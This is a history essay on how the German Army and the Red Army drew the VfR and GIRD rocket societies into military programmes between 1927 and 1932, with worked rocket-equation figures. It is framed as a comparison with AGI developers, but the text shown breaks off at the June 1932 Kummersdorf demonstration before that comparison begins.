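# How the German and Soviet militaries absorbed the early rocket societies, and how far AGI developers resemble them

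## The rocket societies of the 1920s and 1930s and what they wanted

The rocket societies were voluntary groups that promoted spaceflight in the 1920s and 1930s. Most held lectures and printed magazines, and a few built rockets. Among those few, the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel, or VfR) in Germany and the Group for the Study of Reactive Motion (GIRD, from its Russian initials) in Moscow flew some of the world's first liquid-fuel rockets. By 1934 the VfR had dissolved and the German Army had begun hiring its engineers, while the Soviet government had merged GIRD with a Red Army laboratory. Former VfR members later helped build the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany used from 1944, and a former head of GIRD directed the launch of the first satellite in 1957.

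In both countries, a civilian group's people, knowledge and equipment passed into a military programme, so "absorption" is a fair word for what happened. The companies now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, can be compared with the rocket societies. They too grew out of a small community whose aim most outsiders thought fanciful, and governments now take a close interest in what they make. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what the rocket societies were before any army became involved with them.

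### How a rocket works, and why spaceflight needs liquid fuel

A rocket throws part of its own mass backwards, and by Newton's third law this pushes the rocket forwards. It works without air, although much of the public in the 1920s thought that a rocket needed air to push against. *Prelude to the Space Age* (Winter, 1983), a history of the rocket societies up to 1940, credits their members with correcting that mistake.

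The size of the push follows from a short argument. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a certain exhaust speed. Momentum has to balance, so the rocket gains a speed equal to the exhaust speed times dm/m. A kilogram of propellant therefore does more good late in the burn, when the rocket is light, than at the start. Adding up all the small gains gives the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (full mass ÷ empty mass)

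Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the empty mass is whatever remains once the propellant has gone: tanks, motor and cargo.

Winter gives an average exhaust speed of 1,700 metres per second for the later German amateur rockets. With that exhaust speed, a rocket that weighs 20 kg full and 10 kg empty gains 1,700 × ln 2, or about 1,180 m/s, ignoring gravity and air resistance. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,800 m/s. To reach that speed, a single-stage rocket with the same motor would have to weigh about 98 times as much full as empty, and nobody can build tanks that light. The ratio falls to about 13 at an exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s and rises to about 17,000 at 800 m/s, a fair figure for gunpowder. Engineers can also get around this limit by stacking rockets and dropping each one when it is empty, an idea the enthusiasts already knew.

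The spaceflight pioneers cared a great deal about propellants. A solid-propellant rocket burns a powder charge inside its own case. It is simple and cheap, and in the 1930s it suited short-range artillery, but the whole case has to withstand the pressure of the burning, which makes it heavy. A liquid-propellant rocket keeps a fuel such as petrol or alcohol in one tank and an oxidiser, usually liquid oxygen, in another, and burns them together in a small chamber. The tanks can be light, and the best liquid combinations release far more energy per kilogram than gunpowder. But liquid-propellant rockets are harder to build. Liquid oxygen boils at minus 183 °C, so valves freeze. The chamber needs cooling to keep it from melting, and compressed gas or a pump has to force the liquids in at a steady rate. Most of the amateurs' failures were caused by one of these problems.

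### Oberth's book and the German society

Spaceflight became a popular cause in Germany largely because of *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* (The Rocket into Planetary Space), published in 1923 by Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking teacher from Transylvania in Romania. The American physicist Robert Goddard had described a Moon rocket four years earlier, but it was unmanned and ran on solid fuel, and he kept his work to himself after newspapers made fun of him. Oberth wrote about sending people into space. He discussed space suits, food, orbiting stations and what a crew might usefully do there, and he showed mathematically that liquid-fuel rockets could in principle carry them. Winter thinks readers had been hoping to hear this, and that Oberth's main contribution was to turn spaceflight into an engineering problem that someone could start working on.

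Max Valier, an Austrian writer and lecturer, published a popular account of Oberth's ideas in 1924, and Willy Ley, a young science writer, published another in 1926. Oberth and Ley also advised the director Fritz Lang on his film *Frau im Mond* (Woman in the Moon), which was in cinemas by October 1929.

The VfR came out of this excitement. On 5 July 1927 nine men and one woman, two of them clergymen, met in the parlour of the Golden Sceptre, a tavern in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland). Valier had suggested a club to raise money for Oberth's experiments, and Johannes Winkler, an engineer then working as a church administrator, handled the registration. The local court objected to the name because *Raumschiffahrt* ("space travel") was not a word in German, but accepted it on condition that the founders define the word in their articles.

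They meant to develop large spacecraft out of small projects, and one of their slogans was "Help create the spaceship!" They talked of raising 200,000 Reichsmarks, but they had no real plan. According to Winter, only the British society produced a design for a spacecraft, just before the war, and members generally trusted that the technical answers would come.

Membership of the VfR reached about 500 within a year, 870 by September 1929 and more than 1,000 soon afterwards, but few members did experiments. About a fifth of the members in 1927 were engineers, and most members lived far from any rocket work. In return for their dues they received a journal, *Die Rakete*. According to P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, more than 600 people left when the society dropped the journal at the end of 1929 to pay for experiments.

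The leading figures changed at about the same time. Winkler, the first president, left to build his own rockets, and in February 1931 he flew what contemporaries called the first liquid-fuel rocket in Europe. Valier began riding rocket cars and sleds, partly with the car maker Fritz von Opel, until a liquid-fuel engine exploded and killed him in May 1930. Oberth took over as president, but he was a theorist with little talent for workshops or committees, and in 1930 he went home to Romania to teach. That left a more practical group. Ley handled publicity and wrote to enthusiasts abroad. Rudolf Nebel, a wartime fighter pilot, had sold kitchen gadgets before Oberth hired him to help with a rocket for Lang's film. He was good at getting things free from companies and officials. Klaus Riedel designed most of the rockets that flew. Wernher von Braun, an eighteen-year-old apprentice at an engineering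 works, joined in the spring of 1930.

Academics mostly kept their distance. Some of their objections were reasonable. The rockets of the day were weak, the engineering task was huge, and nobody knew what cosmic rays would do to a crew. A few thought only atomic energy would work. But Winter writes that scientists were also embarrassed, and feared their colleagues would link them with cranks. In 1931 a member of the American society asked a visiting astronomer from the Mount Wilson Observatory whether Goddard would get to the Moon. The astronomer, taken aback, replied that nobody ever would, on ballistic grounds. But in July 1930 Franz Ritter, who directed the Reich Institute for Chemistry and Technology in Berlin, agreed to test one of the VfR's motors, though he had no money to offer, and signed a certificate when it worked.

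Winter asked nearly all the survivors he interviewed, from several countries, what the members had wanted. Theorists such as Oberth and idealists excited about the coming space age certainly wanted spaceflight. But most members in the 1930s were engineers. Many of them liked the problem of building a motor that nobody had built before, and some cared less about the planets than about mail rockets or fast aircraft. The Depression brought in more such engineers. Von Braun recalled that unemployed engineers came to the VfR's test site to keep up their skills and had plenty of free time. So the society's members did not all share a dream of spaceflight, and those who mainly wanted to build a better motor could do it for any employer with a test stand.

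### The Soviet enthusiasts

In Russia the theory came earlier and reached fewer people. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a deaf and largely self-taught schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, published the mathematics of rocket flight in a 1903 article that also proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The rocket equation is still named after him. Only about 7,500 copies of his writings circulated over some thirty years. He became famous after October 1923, when the newspaper *Izvestiia* ran a story about Oberth and Goddard. *Making Spaceflight Modern* (Siddiqi, 2007) describes how Tsiolkovsky hurried his old work back into print, and how the Soviet press promoted him as the Russian who had developed the theory first.

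Tsiolkovsky was in his late sixties and hated to travel. The movement drew its energy from Fridrikh Tsander, an engineer from Riga whose motto was "Forward to Mars!" In 1922 he gave up his job at an aircraft factory to design a spaceplane that would melt down its own aluminium parts and burn them as fuel, and his former workmates took up a collection to feed him. Tsander also said that Lenin had once met him and taken an interest in his work. Winter accepts the story, including Lenin's promise of support. Siddiqi, working from the archives, writes that the meeting "most certainly never happened", and the Communist Party's own historical institute found no evidence for it when a leading rocket designer asked. Siddiqi's account is better supported. The legend makes the Soviet state look like a patron of spaceflight from the beginning, which it was not in the 1920s.

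The first Soviet rocket society began in April 1924, when students at the Zhukovskii air force academy in Moscow set up a rocket section with 25 members. They planned to study the rocket's military uses, among other subjects. On 30 May they held a public lecture. Tickets sold out two days ahead, the museum that hosted it called the police to manage the crowd, and 179 people signed up for a larger Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications ("communications" was the usual term for travel). That autumn, after false reports that Goddard was firing a rocket at the Moon, so many people came to hear about it that mounted militia turned out and the organisers had to repeat the event on two more days.

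Tsander wanted a laboratory and test rockets immediately. He got neither, and the society's planned journal never appeared. By mid-December 1924 its secretary was telling Tsiolkovsky that the society was in liquidation. Winter attributes the collapse to lack of money, the unsettled state of the country and perhaps the Goddard fiasco. Siddiqi has a better explanation. The Moscow city council refused to register the society because, it said, the members lacked scientific standing, and the professor who had sponsored the society declined to join. A Breslau court had allowed the VfR to exist after objecting to a word, but the Moscow society could not continue unregistered, however many people bought tickets.

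After that, enthusiasts who wanted to build rockets needed a sponsor inside the state. Tsander tried for years and finally found one in Osoaviakhim, the Soviet mass society for civil defence, aviation and chemistry. It was officially a voluntary body that supported gliding and sports aircraft, but it also ran civil defence exercises and trained wireless operators and machine-gunners. Winter calls it paramilitary, and "voluntary" only in the Soviet sense. Sergei Korolev, a 24-year-old aircraft engineer and glider designer who had met Tsander in 1931, persuaded Osoaviakhim to become the sponsor. Korolev was more practical than Tsander and wanted to start by putting a rocket motor on an aeroplane.

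GIRD was at work by September 1931. On 18 November Osoaviakhim signed a contract with Tsander for a motor to drive a rocket plane, with a reward of 1,000 roubles and a flight test due within ten weeks. The contract was titled "Socialist Agreement on Strengthening the Defense of the USSR". Winter describes GIRD in its first year as civilian, voluntary and free of the Army. It was free of the Army, but it depended from the start on a single state-sponsored body, Osoaviakhim, which paid for rockets in the name of defence. In this it differed from the VfR, which answered to its members and donors and could, at least in principle, turn a customer away.

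The members worked in a former wine cellar in Moscow and joked that the group's initials stood for a group of engineers working for nothing. But the arrangement helped sister groups form in Leningrad and in cities as far away as Baku and Arkhangelsk. There were about 1,000 members across the country, and by the end of 1933 about 100 people worked for the Moscow group. Korolev ran it from May 1932 and divided it into four teams. Tsander led the work on liquid-fuel motors, Mikhail Tikhonravov on several of the rockets meant to fly, Yuri Pobedonostsev on ramjets and solid-fuel projectiles, and Korolev himself on rocket planes. None of them knew at first that the Gas Dynamics Laboratory, which the Red Army ran in secret in Leningrad, already had a working liquid-fuel engine.

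### What the amateurs built, and how far it was from orbit

The Germans began with very little. Oberth never finished the rocket he had promised for the premiere of Lang's film, but he and Nebel learned from the attempt, and the VfR inherited the tools. The motor that Ritter certified on 23 July 1930 ran for 90 seconds on 6 kg of liquid oxygen and 1 kg of petrol, with enough thrust to hold up a weight of about 7 kg. Those figures imply an exhaust speed of roughly 880 m/s, hardly better than gunpowder. That summer Nebel, Riedel and a friend tested their first small rocket, the Mirak (from "minimum rocket"), on a farm belonging to Riedel's grandparents. They invited the mayor to the first launch, on 7 September, but the Mirak exploded.

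Three weeks later Nebel and Riedel took over a disused ammunition depot in the north of Berlin for a nominal rent and named it the Raketenflugplatz, or rocket airfield. About fifteen jobless craftsmen lived there rent-free in exchange for work. By the spring of 1931 the group had a new egg-shaped motor that gave 32 kg of thrust on 160 grams of propellant a second. These figures imply an exhaust speed of about 1,960 m/s, more than double the figure of the previous July, though the speed in flight was probably nearer the 1,700 m/s average of later rockets. This gain in exhaust speed was the amateurs' most solid achievement, although spectators could not see it.

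The first flight was an accident on 10 May 1931, when a rocket broke loose from its test stand and rose 18 metres. Riedel's team repaired it, renamed it the Repulsor after the spaceships in a novel, and flew it on purpose four days later. Ley's notes record 87 flights and more than 270 tests on the stand by May 1932. The society flew its rockets in the suburbs of the capital, and in October 1931 a Repulsor came down on a police building. The police banned the flights for three weeks, then allowed them again, but required a special permit for any rocket weighing more than 5 kg with fuel.

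GIRD did not fly a rocket until 1933. Tsander's first motor, adapted from a blowtorch, gave 145 grams of thrust. The contract motor for the rocket plane reached the test stand in March 1933, more than a year late. Tsander, worn out, was away at a spa, and he died of typhoid that month. The plane never flew under rocket power. The group's first rocket to fly, Tikhonravov's GIRD-09, went up on 17 August. It burned jellied petrol with liquid oxygen, so it counts as a hybrid of solid and liquid types. "She really flew," said Korolev, apparently surprised. GIRD-X, which Tsander had begun and which used only liquids, followed on 25 November. By then the government had already ordered GIRD's merger with the Army's laboratory.

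Winter's figures for the main rockets are these:

| Rocket | Date | Thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirak I (VfR) | Summer 1930 | up to 4.5 kg | Exploded before its first flight |
| Early Repulsors (VfR) | May 1931 | not recorded | 18 m up at first; over 600 m along the ground within two weeks |
| Later Repulsors (VfR) | August 1931 to 1932 | up to 60 kg | About 1.5 km up; 5 km along the ground |
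| GIRD-09 | August 1933 | 52 kg | 400 m up; a later version about 1,370 m |
| GIRD-X | November 1933 | 70 kg | 75 to 80 m up, then veered off and fell |

Ignoring air resistance, a body must leave the ground at roughly 170 m/s, about 2 per cent of orbital speed, to coast up to 1.5 km. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so each kilogram of a good Repulsor had about one two-thousandth of the kinetic energy it would have needed in orbit. A bigger Repulsor would not have solved this, because size does not appear in the rocket equation. The amateurs needed a faster exhaust, lighter tanks, several stages and a way to keep the rocket pointed upwards, and each of these required years of paid work by specialists.

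The rocket societies had far too little money for what they wanted. Ley put the price of an early Repulsor, one of the VfR's rockets, at eight dollars. The best patron the VfR ever had was Hugo Hückel, a manufacturer of aluminium and hats, who had been sending 500 marks a month for experiments. In 1932, with six million Germans out of work, Hückel stopped paying and the VfR's membership fell below 300.

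## Why the German and Soviet armies wanted rockets

The German and Soviet armies wanted rockets for the same reason they wanted guns, to drop explosives or gas on an enemy some kilometres away. They did not get the idea from the rocket societies. The Red Army's rocket laboratory was three years older than the first Soviet society, and the officer who started the German programme was writing about ballistics before the VfR existed. The spaceflight craze affected when the Germans began much more than what they wanted rockets for.

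### Karl Becker's two rockets

Karl Becker was an artillery officer with a doctorate in engineering. He had studied ballistics, the science of how projectiles fly, under Carl Cranz in Berlin, and he contributed to the 1926 edition of Cranz's textbook. Winter thinks Becker may have written its long section on rockets, which covered Goddard's 1919 paper and Oberth's spaceships. By 1929 Becker headed the ballistics and munitions section of the Army Ordnance Office (Heereswaffenamt), which developed the German Army's weapons.

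He had also worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 125 km away in the spring of 1918. The historian Michael Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, calls the bombardment spectacular but rather ineffective. Walter Dornberger, the artillery captain who had run the rocket work under Becker, said in a 1962 talk, *The German V-2*, that each shell carried only 10 kg of explosive. A shell has to gain all its speed inside the barrel, so longer range requires higher pressure and a heavier gun. A rocket keeps accelerating after it leaves the ground, and its launcher can be little more than a rail.

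The publicity around Valier's and Opel's rocket cars prompted Becker to order a subordinate, Captain von Horstig, in 1929 to review the literature and judge what liquid-fuel rockets might do for the Army. Von Horstig's report is lost, but Dornberger remembered that the inquiry turned up "more fiction than fact". Even so, at the end of 1929 the Defence Minister, Wilhelm Groener, authorised rocket research for military purposes.

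The first goal was a solid-propellant battlefield rocket with a range of three to five miles (5 to 8 km), cheap and simple enough to fire in quick succession, according to Anatoly Zak, who runs the space history site RussianSpaceWeb. Its obvious weakness was accuracy. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, gives the example of a spinning rocket that a Swedish officer, Wilhelm Unge, had patented early in the century. At about 4,000 yards (3.7 km), it was roughly a third as accurate as a light howitzer. If shots scatter three times as widely in both directions, they cover nine times the area, so an army needs about nine times as many to hit a target equally hard. German arms makers tried Unge's rocket a few years before the First World War and chose mortars instead.

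An army can tolerate that scatter if it fires many rockets at once, or if it fills them with gas, which spreads and so does not have to land exactly on target. Becker wanted to do both. He recommended developing rockets "in the first place as gas weapons", and argued that even the crude rockets available in 1914–1918 would have delivered gas better than the projectors the armies used. Zak and Neufeld connect the gas with the short-range solid rocket, while the official history quotes Becker on gas in long-range precision rockets, so he probably had it in mind for both.

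Dornberger joined von Horstig between the spring of 1930 and April 1931 (accounts differ), and Becker gave him two jobs. He was to make solid rockets into a weapon that could fire "an avalanche of missiles" over five or six miles. Then he was to develop a liquid-propellant rocket that would carry more than any artillery shell and fly farther than any gun could shoot. Becker told him that secrecy was paramount.

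Artillerymen could hope for a useful long-range weapon from liquid-fuel rockets long before anyone could hope for a satellite. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile needs a speed of about 1,100 m/s to travel 125 km, the range of the Paris Gun. That is a seventh of orbital speed. By the rocket equation, a rocket with the 1,700 m/s exhaust of the later VfR motors could reach 1,100 m/s if its fueled weight was a little less than twice its empty weight. A real rocket loses speed to gravity and air resistance, so it would need more propellant, and it would also need steering.

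Becker also had money. On 17 December 1930 Colonel Erich Karlewski, a rocket enthusiast who helped decide what the Ordnance Office spent on experiments, chaired a meeting that gave the programme the equivalent of $50,000 a year. Winter considers this the real start of the Army's rocket work. The budget was about 210,000 marks a year, at roughly 4.2 marks to the dollar. That was slightly more than the VfR's founders had talked of raising to build a spaceship, and 35 times what the society's most generous patron gave in a year. But Dornberger remembered the early years as a constant struggle for funds.

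The Army nearly dropped liquid-propellant rockets from its programme in the early 1930s, when its interest in them depended on very few people. In 1931 a branch chief in the Ordnance Office reported that such a rocket could never lift itself off the ground. He was right about the motor the Army had been testing, which produced 27 kg of thrust but weighed 181 kg with its tanks. But in the same year the VfR was flying liquid-fuel rockets in the north of Berlin. In January 1932 Becker himself reported that "the only practical propellant at the moment is still black powder". Dornberger, who recalled von Horstig as negative about liquid fuel, persuaded Becker to let the work continue and even expand.

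Becker and his officers made more ambitious arguments to their superiors over the 1930s. Neufeld writes that they believed a new missile could do great psychological damage, and that they warned, based on sketchy information about foreign work, that Germany must not fall behind in a missile race. Many of the generals they had to convince had been artillery officers in the First World War and were receptive.

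### The Red Army's laboratory

The Soviet programme began with a chemical engineer, Nikolai Tikhomirov, who had been studying rockets since 1894. In 1915 he patented what he called self-propelled mines for air and water, and the tsar's Navy Ministry was still considering his proposals when the revolution came. In May 1919, during the civil war, he wrote to an official in Lenin's government asking for state support so that his rocket weapons could "help to strengthen the Republic". After several reviews, the government gave him a laboratory in Moscow on 1 March 1921, two years before Oberth's book appeared. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Gas Dynamics Laboratory*, the commander of the armed forces, Sergei Kamenev, personally helped to settle the matter. Tikhomirov had ten staff, a two-storey house and 17 machine tools.

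Tikhomirov wanted to replace black powder with smokeless powder, the stronger propellant used in modern guns. Smokeless powder for guns comes in small grains that burn almost at once. A rocket needs thick sticks that burn steadily, because a sudden burst of gas would split the case. The usual manufacturing method used a solvent that then had to evaporate, which is difficult in a thick stick. The chemists working with Tikhomirov mixed in TNT instead, and by 1924 they could press usable charges. On 3 March 1928, at a range near Leningrad, the laboratory fired its first smokeless-powder rocket, which was started off by a mortar and flew 1,300 metres. Later that year the laboratory, by then in Leningrad, became the Gas Dynamics Laboratory (GDL).

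GDL developed rockets for aircraft as well as artillery. A heavy gun's recoil would damage a light aeroplane, but a rocket produces almost none. In 1932 GDL fired 82 mm rockets from a fighter. It also fitted powder rockets to an eight-tonne bomber, which cut the take-off run to a quarter. For ground use it tried calibres up to 410 mm and planned a half-tonne rocket with a range of 8 km.

Making the rockets fly straight took longer. GDL first used some of the exhaust gas to spin them, but this used up about a quarter of the charge. In 1933 its engineers tried tail fins much wider than the body, which gave good accuracy without spin. Becker had reported in January 1932 that spin was the only reliable way to stabilize small and medium rockets, so the Soviet engineers had moved ahead of the Germans in this area.

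Liquid fuel began as a sideline at GDL. In 1929 the laboratory hired Valentin Glushko, a 21-year-old graduate of Leningrad University, to work on electric and liquid-fuel engines. In 1931 his was the only one of GDL's five research departments that worked on anything except powder. He ran nearly 50 tests that year, with engines that gave about 6 kg of thrust, and by 1933 he had engines that gave 150 kg. By the end of 1933 he had settled on nitric acid and kerosene as the best propellants. Unlike liquid oxygen, nitric acid does not boil away, so a crew can fill a rocket and keep it ready.

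The laboratory grew quickly once it had a powerful backer. In July 1931 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's chief of armaments, moved GDL into his own organisation and took personal control of its research. He visited several times in the next two years, and in the autumn of 1933, around the time GDL merged with GIRD, he watched tests of its solid-fuel missiles. GDL's staff grew from 23 in 1923 to 77 in 1931, then to 120 in 1932 and 200 in 1933.

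The work Tukhachevsky supported suggests his reasons. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, argues that a military rocket could be worth having in three ways. It could be cheap enough to fire in large numbers, destructive enough for a single one to justify its price, or reusable because a pilot could fly it back. Designs in between were worth little. A small liquid-fuel missile was too expensive to fire at trenches and did too little damage to a city. Soviet output per head was only about two-fifths of Germany's, so cheap powder rockets suited the Red Army best, and they promised results soon. GDL had tested nine types by 1933. Harrison calls Tukhachevsky the army's leading proponent of rocketry in all its applications, which would explain why he also kept Glushko's engine work going. Other Soviet officials suspected that the people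 who wanted large liquid-fuel rockets were more interested in going into space, and Harrison thinks they were at least partly right.

Like Becker, the Soviet military considered using rockets to deliver gas. RussianSpaceWeb reports that it did so because the powder rockets were not very accurate, and that the institute that succeeded GDL developed a chemical version of its 132 mm rocket.

### The Versailles argument

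Popular histories often say that the German Army developed rockets because the Treaty of Versailles did not ban them. After the First World War, the treaty limited the Army to 100,000 men and a fixed number of guns, but its lists did not include rockets. Groener authorised the rocket research three years before Hitler took power. The programme therefore cannot have begun with the episode in the U.S. Army's *Rocket pioneers* in which Dornberger persuades Hitler in the 1930s that rockets might be a way around the treaty.

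Others have made the argument better. Dornberger said in 1962 that the Germans were looking for a superior weapon "which was not prohibited to them" by the treaty. He had first-hand knowledge, but by then he worked for an American aerospace company and had reason to describe the programme as legal. The British official history, which uses German papers, says that the Ordnance Office hoped rockets would relieve an artillery shortage caused by the treaty. Winter also finds ample evidence that the treaty's omission of rockets played a part, but he considers Germany's general move towards rearmament the underlying motive.

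Zak objects that the Army was breaking the treaty anyway. It hid its rocket work as carefully as its forbidden weapons, so he questions whether it mattered which of them the treaty allowed. The Army certainly broke the treaty, which banned a German air force, by secretly training pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union in the late 1920s. The secrecy proves less than Zak suggests, because armies also hide legal weapons to surprise an enemy. But his main point stands, because an army willing to train pilots illegally did not need a loophole to try rockets.

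The military clauses in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919) show that the loophole was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Article 168 allowed Germany to manufacture "any war material" only in works that the Allies had approved, and ordered the closure of all other establishments that made or designed it. On a plain reading, this covered a rocket as soon as someone designed it as a weapon. Article 171 banned poison gas and material specially intended for using it, so Becker's gas rocket would have been illegal even if rockets themselves were allowed. Article 177 forbade clubs and associations to have any connection with a military authority, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's later dealings with the VfR.

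The timing doesn't fit the treaty explanation either. Hitler repudiated the treaty in March 1935, and the programme grew fastest after that, when the army no longer had treaty limits to get around. The Soviet case is even stronger evidence, because the Red Army faced no such limits on its guns and had been funding rocket weapons since 1921.

In the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld dismisses the treaty's omission of rockets as unimportant and calls the usual story "entrenched mythology". But he adds that the treaty had greatly hampered the Army, which took an interest in exotic technologies as possible future weapons. That seems about right. The limits on guns gave German artillery officers an extra reason to look for substitutes. The omission of rockets may have made it easier for a minister to authorise the work, or given him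 an excuse if it came to light, but it does not explain why Becker wanted rockets.

### Engineers and showmen

In the spring of 1930 the Ordnance Office began looking for people who knew how to build rockets. Normally it would have hired a company, but no competent firm was interested. Universities mostly avoided the subject too, and Becker's officers worried that firms and universities would reveal the work through their foreign contacts. So Becker reluctantly turned to private inventors.

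An ordinary officer would have had trouble judging the rocket inventors' work, because they depended on publicity and a rocket firing on a test stand looked impressive whether or not it could ever fly. Dornberger had spent several years at the technical university in Berlin while serving as an artillery officer. He wanted to know how a motor's thrust changed over time, how much fuel it burned per second, how hot it became and which shapes of chamber and nozzle worked best, and he wrote that he was not interested in the sixth decimal place of a trajectory to Venus.

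Wilhelm Belz, active in Cologne in the winter of 1931–1932, had newspaper headlines and letters of recommendation apparently from prominent Nazis. Dornberger looked into his work and concluded that Belz "knew nothing whatever about liquid-propellant rockets". For months Belz had been impressing his followers with an ordinary black-powder rocket inside a gigantic sheet-metal dummy.

Albert Püllenberg in Hanover had no such backers. He founded a small rocket society there in November 1931, aged 18, and worked in a shed near the airport, using curtain rods as fuel tanks. Most of his rockets exploded. But one weighed 15 kg empty and gave 25 kg of thrust, enough to lift itself with some fuel on board, which the Army's own early motor could not do. Dornberger got little usable data from Püllenberg, but told him to take an engineering degree and promised him a job afterwards. Püllenberg joined the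 Army's rocket centre in 1939. Winter dates their meeting to about 1935, so the search for talent went on long after the first survey.

Dornberger's judgement was not perfect. In May 1933 the Army gave some money to Alfons Pietsch, an engineer who had proposed a motor with about 300 kg of thrust, and Pietsch disappeared. Dornberger then tracked down Pietsch's assistant, Arthur Rudolph, who said he had developed the motor himself. Rudolph joined the Army's team in 1935. Most of these stories come from Dornberger's memoirs, which naturally make him look shrewd, but the later careers of Püllenberg and Rudolph support his main point, that some inventors whose rockets were not worth buying were still good hires.

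## How the German Army hired engineers instead of funding their society, 1930–1932

The Army Ordnance Office first gave the VfR money in the spring of 1930, more than two years before it hired anyone from the society. Zak describes an Army subsidy of 5,000 marks that year, which Becker wanted to keep secret. Popular accounts tend to begin later. In Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?*, the Army eventually hears about the society's public launches, and three officers in plain clothes visit the Raketenflugplatz in the spring of 1932. Even Winter calls that visit the first direct contact, though by then Becker had been dealing with the society for two years and had already broken with it once.

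### Army money and a former Army depot

The Army's grant was as much as Hugo Hückel, the society's best private patron, would have given in ten months, but only a little over 2 per cent of the yearly rocket budget the Ordnance Office approved that December. The society had little to show at the time. Oberth's film rocket had never flown, and Ritter did not certify a motor until July.

The Army probably also helped the society get the Raketenflugplatz, though accounts differ on who granted the lease. In Winter's account, Nebel persuaded the city of Berlin to lease the site for about $4 a year. Zak agrees that the city was the landlord but thinks Becker had a hand in the deal. Siebeneichner (2017), in *Die „Narren von Tegel“* (The Fools of Tegel), writes that Nebel had permission from both the Defence Ministry and the city, and that the society owed the land to the Army's support. These accounts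 could all be true if the city owned the land and the ministry had to agree to the lease, which is plausible for a former ammunition depot. The buildings had walls half a metre thick, with earth banks up to the roofs to contain an explosion. The Army had once tested artillery nearby, but moved the work to Kummersdorf in the 1870s because the growing suburbs made it hard to test big guns safely or secretly.

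The VfR was less independent of the Army than it looked, but it was still very poor. In November 1930 Klaus Riedel wrote to his grandmother asking for old mattresses, blankets, kitchen towels and two stoves. He told her that the newspapers made the place look like a grand undertaking, and that it was one because they were building it with almost no money.

### Publicity and secrecy

The society depended on gifts, so newspaper coverage mattered. Members could watch demonstrations free, but other visitors paid. Ley had coined the name Raketenflugplatz, which the press liked at once, though von Braun remembered people joking that the group had a rocket airfield and no rocket. In February 1931 a Cologne illustrated magazine put one of the workers on its cover in a home-made asbestos suit. Its reporters had watched a motor firing and found the motor disappointing.

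Becker disliked all this. His officers feared that Nebel's sensational articles would eventually reveal that the Army was paying the society, and thus that it was interested in rockets. Nebel would not change his ways, and Becker began to distance himself from the society.

Nebel was willing to work on weapons. Some time in 1930 or 1931 he sent Becker a "Confidential Memo on Long Range Artillery" that proposed further cooperation, but Becker did not answer it. In a 1931 interview Nebel denied any warlike intentions but conceded that the rocket might make an unsurpassable defensive weapon. He also circulated a leaflet on "rocket torpedoes", in 1932 by his own account and in 1934 according to Neufeld. He seems to have wanted the Army as a customer while he kept running the Raketenflugplatz in public. Becker could not accept the publicity, but he never offered the society enough money to operate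 without it.

In May 1931, the month the Repulsors first flew, Becker sent the Ordnance Office's aviation section a negative assessment of the society's work. The timing suggests that he objected at least partly to the people, since the rockets were getting better.

### The contract with Heylandt

Five months later Becker approached a company instead. Paul Heylandt's firm in Berlin produced liquid oxygen and had worked with Max Valier on his last rocket cars. After Valier's death the firm built another car and tested it in the spring of 1931. The car's motor could apparently produce 160 kg of thrust, and its own fuel cooled it. In this method, now called regenerative cooling, the fuel flows through a jacket around the combustion chamber, absorbing heat from the metal before it enters the chamber and burns.

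Becker considered buying the car motor and testing it at Kummersdorf, but in the end he bought only research. In December 1931 the Army gave Heylandt a contract to study the best design for a combustion chamber and its nozzle, and the company delivered its findings by the end of April 1932. Dornberger's complaint that no competent company was interested was a little unfair to Heylandt, which had more experience with liquid-fuel motors than any other German firm and accepted the Army's contract.

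According to Winter, the contract produced a small double-walled motor with 20 kg of thrust. He says this was the overweight motor that nearly ended the Army's interest in liquid fuel. That is doubtful, because Dornberger dated the report condemning the overweight motor to 1931, before Heylandt had delivered anything. Either Dornberger's date is a year too early or the Army had tested an earlier motor.

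The arrangement suited Becker because Heylandt could answer a narrow technical question for a fee and did not depend on newspaper stories about the Moon to fund its work. But the contract gave the Army a study and no rocket, while the VfR was regularly flying rockets in the north of Berlin.

### The offer of April 1932

By the middle of April 1932 Nebel had persuaded Becker to look at the society's work again. Becker, von Horstig and Dornberger visited the Raketenflugplatz at least once, dressed as civilians to avoid attention. They hoped for measurements but got few because, Winter explains, the society lacked the instruments. Its engineers could not properly record how a motor's thrust changed during a burn until the spring of 1933. Their pressure readings were always poor, and they had no temperature readings.

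On 23 April Becker offered Nebel 1,367 marks (Winter has 1,360) if one of the society's rockets flew successfully at Kummersdorf. This was less than Hückel had formerly donated in three months, and well under 1 per cent of the Army's annual rocket budget. To get data from the flight, Becker required the rocket to eject a parachute and to release a red flare at its highest point, so that the Army could track it with phototheodolites. These are cameras that record the direction in which they are pointing, and two of them at known positions can fix a rocket's height. According to Siebeneichner, Nebel promised a height of 3.5 km, more than twice what the society's best rockets had reached.

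Nebel did not tell the society's board about any of this, though the VfR's president at the time, Hans-Wolf von Dickhuth-Harrach, was a retired Army major. He told only Riedel and von Braun, because he needed them to carry out the launch. The society therefore never had the chance to accept or refuse the Army's terms. When historians write that the Army dealt with the VfR in 1932, they mean that it dealt with Nebel, Riedel and von Braun.

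### The demonstration at Kummersdorf

The three men drove to Kummersdorf with a "one-stick" Repulsor, a slim rocket 3.6 metres long. It weighed about 20 kg with its propellants and produced about 60 kg of thrust. Compressed nitrogen forced the alcohol fuel into the motor, and a water jacket cooled the motor.

Dornberger remembered the launch as being in August 1932, but most historians put it in June. *Endlich verortet* (Finally Located; Breit, 2025), a study of the Kummersdorf test stands based on archive files, dates it to 22 June. June is much more likely, because plans for the Army's own liquid-fuel test stand appeared two days after the failed launch, according to Neufeld, and Becker's drawing of that stand is dated 24 June.

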